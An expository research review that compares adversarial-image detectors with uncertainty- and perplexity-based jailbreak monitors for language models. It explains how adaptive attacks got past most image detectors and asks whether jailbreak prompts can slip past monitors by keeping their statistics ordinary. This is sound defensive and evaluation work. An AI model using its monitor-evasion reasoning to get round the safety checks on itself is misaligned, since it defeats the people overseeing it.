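# What the failure of adversarial example detectors predicts for uncertainty-based jailbreak monitors

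## Detection signals, thresholds and attackers who know the detector

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model give an answer that its safety training should prevent. Researchers have tried to stop both with detectors, which run a separate test on each input and set aside the ones that look like attacks. Detectors for images have a mostly discouraging record, concentrated between 2017 and 2021. Detectors for prompts are more recent, and many of them use the same kind of signal as the image detectors, some measure of how unusual an input is or how uncertain the model is about it. It is therefore reasonable to use the image record to forecast how well prompt detectors will work, provided the two problems are similar enough.

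The term "adversarial example" dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too small to see could switch a network's prediction, and that the same altered image often fooled other networks. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Shifting the pixel values by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record changed the label to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence. The paper's explanation is that tiny steps add up. If a model computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs with average weight size $m$, and the attacker moves each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon mn$. A photograph has a very large $n$, so the sum can change a lot even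 when each step is invisible.

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) built a harmless stand-in for jailbreaks. They defined an output as unsafe if it contained the word "purple", and fine-tuned models to avoid the word. When asked what red and blue make, one of these models described a colour between the two. A jailbreak in this setting is any prompt that gets the model to print "purple".

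Jailbreak attackers have more freedom than attackers who alter images, because an adversarial image has to stay close to the original, usually under a cap on the size of the change. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody checks prompts by eye, so attackers gain little by making an attack invisible, and the only hard limit is the length of text the model accepts. The paper proposes capping the attacker's computing budget instead.

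Researchers turned to detecting adversarial images after many attempts to make classifiers label them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) noted that none of these attempts had succeeded, and rejecting a suspicious image looked easier. For language models, the appeal of detection is more practical. A monitor can run in front of a model without any retraining, and some signals take almost no extra compute because the model already calculates the necessary probabilities. The system can also respond to an alarm without refusing the prompt. Jain and colleagues suggest passing suspicious prompts to other defences, and *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) uses a lightweight monitor to decide when to call a safety classifier that needs more compute.

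### Perplexity and next-token entropy

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Before each token it assigns a probability to everything in its vocabulary. Perplexity uses only the probability of the token that actually came. For a text $x$ of $t$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before the $i$-th. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their negative logarithms to base 2 are 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is $2^2 = 4$. (Natural logarithms with $\exp$ give the same 4; the two bases only have to match.) On average the model predicted this text as well as if it had faced four equally likely tokens at every step.

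Next-token entropy describes the whole prediction, before any token arrives:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t})\,\log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

with the sum running over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If the model gives four tokens a probability of 1/4 each and everything else zero, the entropy is 2 bits. Whichever of the four then follows, its own negative log-probability is 2 bits too.

In that case the entropy and the negative log-probability are equal, which makes them easy to confuse, but they can differ when the prediction is uneven. A textbook chapter, *N-gram Language Models*, uses the example of a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64 for each of the other four. The entropy is again exactly 2 bits, whichever horse wins. The negative log-probability depends on the winner, and is 1 bit for the favourite and 6 bits for any of the four outsiders.

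Perplexity measures how improbable each token was, while entropy measures how uncertain the model was before seeing it. An odd token therefore raises perplexity immediately but can change entropy only at later positions. Conversely, the model can stay unusually uncertain about what comes next even when every token in the prompt is fairly probable. Alshaalan and Rodrigues try to exploit this difference. They report that machine-optimised attack strings often raise entropy over a long stretch even when the perplexity of the whole prompt is unremarkable.

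Perplexity depends on the model as much as on the text. In the same textbook chapter, the sequence "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 3 under a model that gives three colours equal probability, and 1.89 under one that gives red a probability of 80%. Perplexity also tracks form much more closely than meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports scores from GPT-2, a small older language model, of about 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". Reversing the meaning less than doubles the score, while a typo that leaves the meaning unchanged multiplies it by more than seven.

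That sensitivity to form is why perplexity looked promising for detecting jailbreaks. Some attacks append a string that a search algorithm has assembled token by token, and the early ones read as gibberish. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) found that such strings had very high perplexity under GPT-2, but that jailbreaks written by people scored like ordinary text. Some ordinary prompts, especially short ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English, scored higher than the attacks.

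A monitor has to boil a whole prompt down to one number, and the choice of method matters. The simplest option is the average over the prompt. Jain and colleagues also test a windowed version, which scores the text in chunks and flags the prompt if any chunk exceeds the limit, so that one strange passage does not disappear into a long average. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use a running sum. They take the median and typical spread of the entropy over the system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions, which precede the user's message), and express each later entropy as a number $Z_t$ of spreads above that median. Then they accumulate

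$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

and raise an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. With $k = 0$ and $Z$ values of 1, −2, 1, 1 and 1, the sum runs 1, 0, 1, 2, 3. A lone spike washes out and a sustained rise builds up.

Other monitors measure uncertainty elsewhere. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) computes entropy at a middle layer and checks whether it rises or falls steadily over the prompt, because its overall level is about the same for safe prompts and jailbreaks. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) uses the model's confidence in the first token of its reply, which tends to be lower after a jailbreak.

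### Feature discrepancy

A feature discrepancy is a difference between two internal representations, or two outputs, that should agree on ordinary inputs. The clearest example comes from images. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposed simplifying each image, for instance by reducing its colour depth or smoothing it, and comparing the classifier's predictions on the original and the simplified copy. A follow-up, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), writes the score as

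$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \lVert q(x) - q(\mathrm{squeeze}(x)) \rVert_1$$

where $q(x)$ is the list of class probabilities and the bars mean: add up the absolute differences. The result lies between 0 and 2. If the classifier gives a two-way choice 0.90 and 0.10 before squeezing and 0.85 and 0.15 after, the score is 0.1. If the second pair is 0.20 and 0.80, it is 1.4. A real panda should still look like a panda with fewer colours, whereas a label that hangs on invisible pixel changes may not survive the loss of detail.

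Some prompt monitors use a loosely related idea. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes several that compare a prompt's hidden states or gradients with those of stored safe and unsafe prompts. The score then depends on both the prompt and which reference prompts the developer stored.

### From a score to an alarm

All of these signals are continuous, and a deployed detector has to say yes or no. It does so with a threshold: flag the input if its score $s(x)$ exceeds $\tau$. Tehabsim and colleagues set $\tau$ from a calibration set $C$ of harmless prompts and a target share $\alpha$ of false alarms,

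$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big)$$

where $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the value that a share $1-\alpha$ of the scores do not exceed. With 1,000 harmless prompts and $\alpha$ at 1%, about ten of them score above the threshold.

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never reduces either. The detector's operating point is the chosen threshold and the resulting TPR and FPR. Tehabsim and colleagues use an FPR of 5% to compare with earlier work and 1% as a stricter setting, because even a modest FPR can mean flagging many harmless inputs when most traffic is harmless.

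Papers often report AUROC instead, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at a low FPR. If 5% of harmless prompts, perhaps short snippets of code, score above every attack and the other 95% score below every attack, the AUROC is 0.95. But at a 1% FPR, the threshold falls among the scores of those snippets, above all the attacks, so the TPR is zero. The same detector catches every attack at an FPR of just over 5%.

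TPR counts attack prompts whether or not they would have worked. Alon and Kamfonas chose this deliberately, reasoning that a malicious user is worth spotting even after a failed attempt. An operator who cares about harmful answers needs the joint evasion rate, the share of attempts that get the harmful answer and escape the monitor. If a monitor misses 20% of attempts and a quarter of those get the answer, the joint evasion rate is 5%. The distinction matters most when the attacker changes a prompt to evade the monitor, since the change may also stop the prompt from working.

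### What the attacker knows

Each of these rates describes how a detector performs against a particular set of attacks, made by attackers with some knowledge of the detector or none. There are four cases to distinguish.

- The attacker knows nothing of the detector and attacks the model as if it were unprotected. Carlini and Wagner call this a zero-knowledge adversary.
- The attacker knows the design, including how the defender trained the detector, but lacks the trained detector itself. The usual approach is to train a similar one and hope that attacks on the copy carry over.
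- The attacker can query the system and observe its scores or decisions. This is the black-box case. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains how an attacker can use such answers to train an imitation of the defended model and then work on the imitation.
- The attacker knows everything, including the internals of the model and the detector. This is the white-box case, or perfect knowledge.

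Terms for an attacker with partial knowledge of the defence vary somewhat. Carlini and Wagner use "black-box" for an attacker who knows only the design, and Jain and colleagues use "gray-box" when key parts of the defence stay secret.

Researchers disagree about whether to assume that attackers have white-box access. Jain and colleagues treat white-box robustness as an aspiration for language models, because companies keep the parameters of systems such as ChatGPT secret and anyone who holds a model's weights can train the safety behaviour out of it. Kim and colleagues assume white-box access because attacks built on one model often work on others, so secrecy protects less than it seems to. Both points seem right, but they bear on different claims. A monitor may be worth running against today's attackers even if it isn't robust to one who has studied it.

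A static test uses attacks made without regard to the detector, while an adaptive attack targets that detector using whatever the attacker knows about it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) observes that the original evaluation of feature squeezing was static. An adaptive attacker would look for an image that the classifier gets wrong in the same way before and after squeezing, which keeps the discrepancy between the two predictions small.

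An attack is adaptive only relative to a particular detector. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's benchmark includes some attacks optimised for low perplexity and some that target a well-known safety classifier. These attacks are adaptive against perplexity filters or that classifier, but they are static against the new entropy monitor because nobody designed them to keep its running sum low.

All these signals depend on attacks looking unusual. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, states the assumption behind perplexity filters, which is that attacks sit in a high-perplexity tail, separate from harmless traffic. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* describes jailbreaks as outside the distribution of the model's training data. Such descriptions can be accurate for every attack in a collection and still fail for the next one, because an attacker who knows the signal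 can search for an input that looks ordinary.

An attacker's chance of evading a detector depends on whether the unusualness it measures is something an attack needs in order to work or a side effect of the tools people have used so far. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors in the first large test on images, and concluded that the properties thought to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. For jailbreak prompts, the question is whether an attacker can find text that still gets the harmful answer while its perplexity, entropy or feature discrepancy stays in the ordinary range.

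## Uncertainty and density detectors for images

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tried to evade all ten detection methods proposed in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial images. They had to rebuild seven of the methods because the original authors had not released code.

The tests used two standard sets of small images. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes. Carlini and Wagner aimed every attack at a particular wrong label and measured its distortion, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images when each pixel value counts as one coordinate. Fooling an unprotected MNIST classifier took an average distortion of 2.05. A useful detector should raise that figure a lot or make the attack fail.

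They first attacked each classifier as if it had no detector, and then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. If a detector passed the first test but failed the second, they also tried an intermediate case, in which the attacker knows the detector's design but doesn't have the trained detector. They skipped this case for the other detectors because the first two tests had already made the answer clear.

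### Putting the detector into the attacker's objective

The basic attack looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term keeps $x'$ close to the original $x$. In the second, $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for label $i$, before it converts the scores to probabilities, and $t$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants. With $\kappa = 0$, the loss $\ell$ falls to zero as soon as $t$ has the top score, while a larger $\kappa$ favors a more confident mistake. The constant $c$, which the attacker chooses by search, balances the two terms. Gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts the pixels to lower the total.

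To evade a detector that flags any input scoring above $\tau$, the attacker adds a penalty that is positive while the detector would flag the image and zero once it would not:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \max(s(x') - \tau,\, 0)\big)$$

An example with two coordinates shows how this works. Suppose the input starts at the origin, the classifier changes its label once $x_1 + x_2$ reaches 2, and the detector flags any input with $x_2$ above 0.5. The shortest attack goes to (1, 1), a distance of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and the detector flags it. The classifier is already wrong there, but the detector's penalty is 0.5, so descent lowers $x_2$. The sum then drops below 2, the classifier's term becomes positive again, and descent raises $x_1$. With enough weight on both penalties, the search settles at about (1.5, 0.5), where the classifier is wrong and the detector doesn't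 flag the input. This point is $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.58$ from the origin, so evading the detector requires 12% more distortion. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, which usually gives an attacker many more ways to avoid the detector.

Some detectors are neural networks whose raw score $Z_D$ is positive for a suspected attack. To attack these, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one classifier with an extra label, "adversarial", whose score is $(Z_D + 1)$ times the highest ordinary score. If the highest ordinary score is 10, the extra label scores 12 and is chosen when $Z_D$ is 0.2, but scores 8 and is not chosen when $Z_D$ is −0.2. The attacker can then run the basic attack on the merged classifier, and any input that gets a wrong ordinary label also gets past the detector.

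### Results for the ten detectors

Three of the ten methods train a network to recognise attacks. Three use principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by the directions in which it varies most. Two compare the statistical distribution of suspect images with that of ordinary ones. Of the last two, one randomises the network and the other blurs the image.

| Detector | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker knows the detector fully |
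|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an "adversarial" label | Catches 98.5% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, catching 70% costs an FPR of 40% | 100% success; MNIST distortion rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the image | Catches 98% on MNIST; same weakness on CIFAR-10 | 100% success; MNIST distortion rises to 2.31 |
| Separate network that reads inner layers | Catches 81% at an FPR of 28% on CIFAR-10 | Attack evades it; distortion rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
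| PCA of the image | Works on MNIST; finds no difference on CIFAR-10 | Attack evades it by changing only the leading components |
| Classifier that sees only the leading components | No separate test | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA of inner layers | First stage catches 62% at an FPR of 37% on MNIST, 56% at 40% on CIFAR-10 | No test needed |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Misses sets of 100 attacks on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | No test needed |
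| Kernel density | Works on MNIST; fails on CIFAR-10 | MNIST distortion rises to 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | Catches 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success; distortion rises to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring | Undoes 80% of low-confidence attacks | No extra distortion |

Several of these detectors did badly even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. The network that reads inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks, such as the one-step method behind the panda and gibbon example, and Carlini and Wagner reproduced that figure. With their own stronger attack, it caught 81% while wrongly flagging more than a quarter of ordinary images. Much of the apparent success in the original papers came from testing against weak attacks.

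The PCA result on MNIST had a different cause. Attacked digits differed from ordinary ones in their minor principal components only because the attacks left faint marks on the image border, which is almost always blank in MNIST. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no blank border.

Kernel density has a more principled motivation. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started from the idea that natural images occupy a small, structured region of the space of all possible images (the "data manifold"), and that an attack pushes an image off it. Their detector takes the network's last hidden layer $\phi(x)$ and measures how close it lies to the training images $X_t$ that carry the predicted label:

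$$\hat{K}(x, X_t) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

If the network classifies an image as a truck but the image's internal representation lies far from those of known trucks, the detector assigns it a low density and flags it. The width $\sigma$ determines how close representations must be to count as near.

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that 80% of attacked images had a higher density than the originals, the opposite of what the detector assumes. Feinman and colleagues had found that density fell in 92.4% of cases, but they used a different network and a different Carlini–Wagner attack, one that changes as few pixels as possible. Low density was therefore a property of only some attacks on some networks. On MNIST, the detector worked until the attacker included density in the objective. Carlini and Wagner first found an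 image that fooled the classifier, then modified it until its density was higher than that of half the training images. The resulting distortion, 3.81, was large enough that people could begin to notice the changes.

Hiding the trained detector from attackers made little difference. An attacker with only 5% of the training data, none of it used by the defender, evaded the kernel density detector with no extra distortion. Attacks built on a copy of the retrained classifier fooled the original 98% of the time, the same rate as without the defence, but with 4% more distortion.

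A successful attack shows that some inputs fool this classifier and pass this detector, and that a known method finds them, but not that every detector of the same kind must fail. In the two-coordinate example, a detector that also flagged $x_1$ above 1.2 would be impossible to evade, because the sum could then reach at most 1.7. Whether that detector would be usable depends on how many ordinary inputs have $x_1$ above 1.2. The failure of all ten detectors is good reason to suspect an eleventh, though the ten shared many ideas and came from a single year of work on small images. A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, as dropout uncertainty showed.

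### Dropout uncertainty

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units in a network at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Feinman and colleagues left it on, ran each image through the network 50 times with different units missing, and measured how much the outputs varied. This approximates a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. If many plausible versions of the network classify an image differently, the training data probably did not determine what the image is.

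In Carlini and Wagner's notation, with $F_r(x)$ for the class probabilities on the $r$-th of $L$ random passes, the score is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} \lVert F_r(x) \rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} F_r(x) \Big\rVert^2$$

which is the variance of each class probability, summed over the classes. If every pass gives a two-way choice 0.9 and 0.1, the score is zero. If half the passes give 0.9 and 0.1 and the other half 0.1 and 0.9, the first term is 0.82, the second is 0.5, and the score is 0.32. Carlini and Wagner set the threshold at 0.02 on MNIST, and at that setting the detector caught 96% of simple attacks with an FPR below 1%.

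Feinman and colleagues combined this score with kernel density and reported AUROCs of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on a set of photographed house numbers. The harmless inputs included images with random noise of the same size as the attacks, which made the comparison fair and reasonably demanding. But they trained and tested the combined detector on the same four attack methods.

Their own results also showed that dropout uncertainty could miss attacks. One attack came in two versions that differed only in when they stopped. On CIFAR-10, the version that stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake raised the uncertainty of 83.4% of images, while the version that kept going well past that point raised it for only 4.0%. Density caught most of the second version's images, so the combined score still looked good. Dropout uncertainty seems to have mostly measured how close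 an image lay to the boundary between two labels, and an attacker can move an image away from that boundary by pushing it further into the wrong label's region.

Dropout still held up better than anything else in the ten-detector study. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attempt used the merged-classifier trick from above, with the uncertainty score in place of a detector network, but the detector caught 60% of attacks. This happened because the uncertainty score comes from probabilities while the attack works on raw scores, and no single value of $c$ could balance quantities on such different scales. Dropout would have looked like a partial success if they had stopped there.

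Their second attempt did not use the uncertainty score at all. They drew a set of networks, each with its own fixed choice of missing units, and searched for one image that all of them would give the same wrong label. Their loss was the sum of the ordinary attack loss over these networks,

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

When enough random versions of the network agree on the wrong label, new random versions will probably agree too, so the outputs hardly vary and the uncertainty score stays low. An attack that exploited this succeeded 98% of the time.

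Evading dropout required more distortion than evading most of the other detectors because the image had to fool many networks at once. This is similar to building an attack on one network that also works on another, which on CIFAR-10 takes about four times the distortion of an attack on a single known network. Carlini and Wagner call dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they did not completely break. They also call its MNIST distortion the largest of any defence, although their figure for kernel density, 3.81, is slightly higher than the 3.68 for dropout. On CIFAR-10, distortion increased fivefold, but the baseline was so small that the altered images still looked identical to the originals. Keeping the network secret added little protection here too, since 90% of the MNIST attacks also worked on a network trained on different data, and 98% did after a further 15% increase in distortion.

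### Can a better measure of uncertainty help?

Dropout's relative success encouraged others to look for better measures. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, reported that several kinds of Bayesian network were uncertain about attacked images and recommended them for detection. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, asked which kind of uncertainty a detector should measure. A network can be unsure because an image is ambiguous, such as a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, or because the image is unlike anything in its training data. Only the second should count as suspicious. The entropy of the average prediction mixes the two. Smith and Gal recommended mutual information, which subtracts the part due to ambiguity:

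$$I(x) = H\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=1}^{T} F_r(x)\Big] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=1}^{T} H\big[F_r(x)\big]$$

Suppose every pass assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to two classes. The average prediction and each pass then have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. The image is ambiguous, but the prediction doesn't vary between versions of the network. If half the passes give 0.9 and 0.1 and the other half the reverse, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each pass has only about 0.47, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. Smith and Gal also showed that the variance score is roughly the first term in a series expansion of mutual information, which would explain why Feinman's simpler measure worked as well as it did.

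Smith and Gal pointed out a weakness that follows from the same formula. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the average prediction. If an attacker gets the average prediction to 0.99 and 0.01, both are at most about 0.08 bits. An attack that makes the network confidently wrong therefore lowers the detector's score as a by-product. Smith and Gal also mapped a dropout network's uncertainty across a two-dimensional space of generated digits, and found "holes" where the network was confident about images that were essentially nonsense. They attributed the holes to dropout being a crude approximation. Combining several dropout networks filled some of the holes, and they expected better Bayesian methods to make networks harder to fool.

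Their experiment on photographs of cats and dogs seemed to show that mutual information detects attacks better than entropy, with an AUROC of 0.73 against one iterative attack, compared with 0.07 for entropy. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found that the code cropped the noisy comparison images wrongly, let information leak between images in a batch, and converted outputs to probabilities twice. Once they had corrected these errors, detection was no better than chance. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty helps to catch attacks, although the distinction itself is still valid.

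Feng and colleagues then tested four kinds of Bayesian network. They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that always rejected clean images first 12.5%. On CIFAR-10, the dropout network scored 22.9% under an attack that aimed only to make the classifier wrong. A two-stage attack, which first fooled the classifier and then reduced its uncertainty, lowered the score to 19.7%. Both scores were worse than random rejection because the network was more certain about the attacked images than about the clean ones.

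That seems to conflict with the 95% of attacks that dropout caught on CIFAR-10 when Carlini and Wagner did not try to evade it. The type of attack probably explains the difference. Carlini and Wagner's attack looked for the smallest change that would work, which tends to leave an image just across the decision boundary, where the random versions of the network disagree. Feng and colleagues set a maximum change per pixel and let the attack use all of it, so the images ended up deep inside the wrong class. The two versions of the attack in Feinman's paper had shown the same pattern seven years earlier.

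The results for one of the four methods, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, partly support Smith and Gal's hope, since better inference seems to help a little on the easiest problem, MNIST. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximates the full distribution over weights far more accurately than dropout. Under the two-stage attack, it scored 60.2% on MNIST, somewhat above chance, compared with 27.3% for dropout. On a similar set of clothing images it fell to 41.3%, and it is too slow for networks with more than a few hundred thousand weights.

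An attacker can also target uncertainty directly. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) searched for the smallest change to an input that produced the wrong label with about 95% confidence, without raising uncertainty above its level on the original input. The search succeeded every time on a Gaussian process classifier, a Bayesian model whose uncertainty varies smoothly enough for the search to work well. A Bayesian neural network that they had not attacked also misclassified many of the altered inputs, often with low uncertainty. The tasks were small, with two classes and 750 training examples, but the transfer suggests that different Bayesian models are uncertain about similar inputs, so switching models may not offer much protection.

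### When designers attack their own detectors

Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019) refined the dropout approach in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*. For each image, their detector chooses the probability of keeping each hidden unit so that the output varies as little as possible. They expected this to reduce variation more on ordinary images than on attacked ones, and so to reduce false alarms. Against a mixture of fixed attacks, AUROC rose from 0.717 with plain dropout to 0.760 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.661 to 0.704 on cats and dogs.

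They also ran an adaptive test, which few of the earlier papers had done. The attacker's objective combined the classification error with a penalty on output variance. A heavier penalty made the attack fool the classifier less often, while the detector's AUROC fell only slightly for some versions and rose slightly for plain dropout. On its face this is encouraging, since it suggests that an attacker can't easily fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time.

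But the attack took a single gradient step. Even without any penalty, the one-step method left the cats-and-dogs classifier 75% accurate, while an iterative attack with the same limit on pixel changes cut its accuracy to 13%. A single step is also particularly bad at evading detection. In the two-coordinate example, the detector's penalty is zero at the origin, so the first step goes directly toward (1, 1) and the detector flags the result. Only later steps can change direction to reach (1.5, 0.5). Sheikholeslami and colleagues acknowledged that their objective was hard to optimise because the sampling probabilities change with the image. Their result doesn't settle whether low variance and a wrong label conflict, or whether the attack was too weak to achieve both.

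Detector designers now generally know about this problem. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which proposes a new detector, warns that detectors can look effective against fixed attacks and fail once attackers include the detector's score in their objective. Some recent work responds by testing images in batches. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a set of known clean ones and raises an alarm if the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, with a false-alarm rate of 5% per batch. Maximum mean discrepancy, which failed in 2017, works the same way. *USAD* combines two measures of uncertainty based on the network's internal features: how widely the features spread across the batch, and how they respond when random noise is added to each image.

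In batches of ten attacked CIFAR-10 images, the spread measure flagged every batch under an ordinary iterative attack, but only 18.6% when the attacker also minimised that measure. The combined test's detection rate fell from 100% to 81.8%, and returned to 100% with batches of 30 or more. This is much better than any detector's result in 2017, and the attack was iterative and targeted the right score. However, only the test's designers have reported the result so far, and a batch alarm doesn't identify which images are attacks. Every image in these batches was also an attack. When four-fifths of a batch of 50 was harmless, the combined test flagged only 35% of batches, even though the attacker wasn't trying to evade it.

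## Feature-discrepancy and noise-response detectors for images

Some detectors slightly alter each image, such as by blurring it or adding noise, and measure how much the classifier's output changes. Their designers expected the output to change more for adversarial images than for ordinary ones. It did for the attacks they had, but an attacker who knows how the detector alters images can usually design an attack that accounts for it.

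### Feature squeezing

For the final detector in *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi compared the classifier's prediction on each image with its predictions on simplified copies, and used the largest discrepancy as the score. For MNIST, they made one copy by turning every pixel black or white and another by smoothing the image slightly. For colour images, they reduced the colour depth less drastically and used two kinds of smoothing. They set the threshold using only harmless images, aiming for an FPR below 5%.

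Against eleven kinds of static attack, the detector caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST at an FPR of 4.0%, 85% on CIFAR-10 at 4.9%, and 86% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at 8.3%. But on CIFAR-10 it caught only 21% of one-step attacks and 55% of basic iterative ones, which are among the oldest methods. Xu and colleagues suspected that squeezing removes small changes better than large ones.

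The thresholds help to explain why colour images were harder. The score runs from 0 to 2, and the MNIST threshold was only 0.0029 because squeezing hardly changes the prediction on an ordinary digit. On CIFAR-10 the threshold had to be 1.14, because squeezing often changes the prediction on ordinary pictures too. An adversarial image can therefore have a high score and still pass. For example, if a classifier choosing between two labels gives the wrong one a probability of 0.55 and squeezing cuts this to 0.02, the score is 1.06. The image passes, even though squeezing has almost completely undone the attack.

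Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, got past the detector without targeting it. They kept the published thresholds and raised $\kappa$, which makes an attack aim for a more confident mistake. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled both the classifier and the detector 32% of the time at $\kappa = 10$, the value in the original tests, and 96% of the time at $\kappa = 50$. The average distortion rose from 0.27 to 1.42. On MNIST, raising $\kappa$ from 10 to 40 increased the success rate from zero to 87%. Squeezing seems not to correct confident mistakes, so the original evaluation was weak even as a test against attacks that ignore the detector.

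Warren He and colleagues had already attacked an earlier version in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. Rounding pixels makes gradient descent difficult, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same. They therefore followed the gradients through the original image and the smoothed copy but not the rounded copy, and checked each intermediate image against the full detector. With repeated random starts, the attack succeeded on every image they tried. Average distortion rose from 1.38 to 4.76 on MNIST and from 0.21 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The detector rated the attacked CIFAR-10 images as slightly more ordinary than the originals, with an average score of 0.168 compared with 0.225.

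The same paper tested whether combining several weak detectors would make a strong one. It combined kernel density with two trained detector networks from the ten-detector study and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. The distortion an attack needed on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.11 to 0.18, partly because attacks carried over between detectors. Images that evaded one of the trained networks also evaded kernel density at least 92% of the time, though only about a fifth of the images made to evade kernel density evaded either network.

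Xu and colleagues replied by running the attack code from Warren He's group on their newer MNIST detector, whose threshold was about a hundred times lower. The attack now succeeded 68% of the time when any wrong label would do, and 24% when it had to produce the least likely label. They also objected that the attack could change pixels by any amount and that many of the resulting digits looked obviously tampered with. When they clipped each pixel's change to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a common limit for MNIST, its success rate fell to 1% or less.

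This last result makes sense because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. The rounding cutoff is 0.5, so a change of at most 0.3 cannot push a pixel below 0.2 or above 0.8 across it, and the black-and-white copy stays almost the same whatever the attacker does. If the classifier still labels that copy correctly, a wrong label on the original must produce a discrepancy. With changes limited to 0.3, feature squeezing arguably withstood an outside attack.

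The claim is narrow, however, because the argument depends on images that are already almost black and white. Xu and colleagues ran no adaptive test on colour images because they lacked a suitable implementation of one of the smoothing filters. Clipping a finished attack is also a weaker test than searching for one within the limit from the start.

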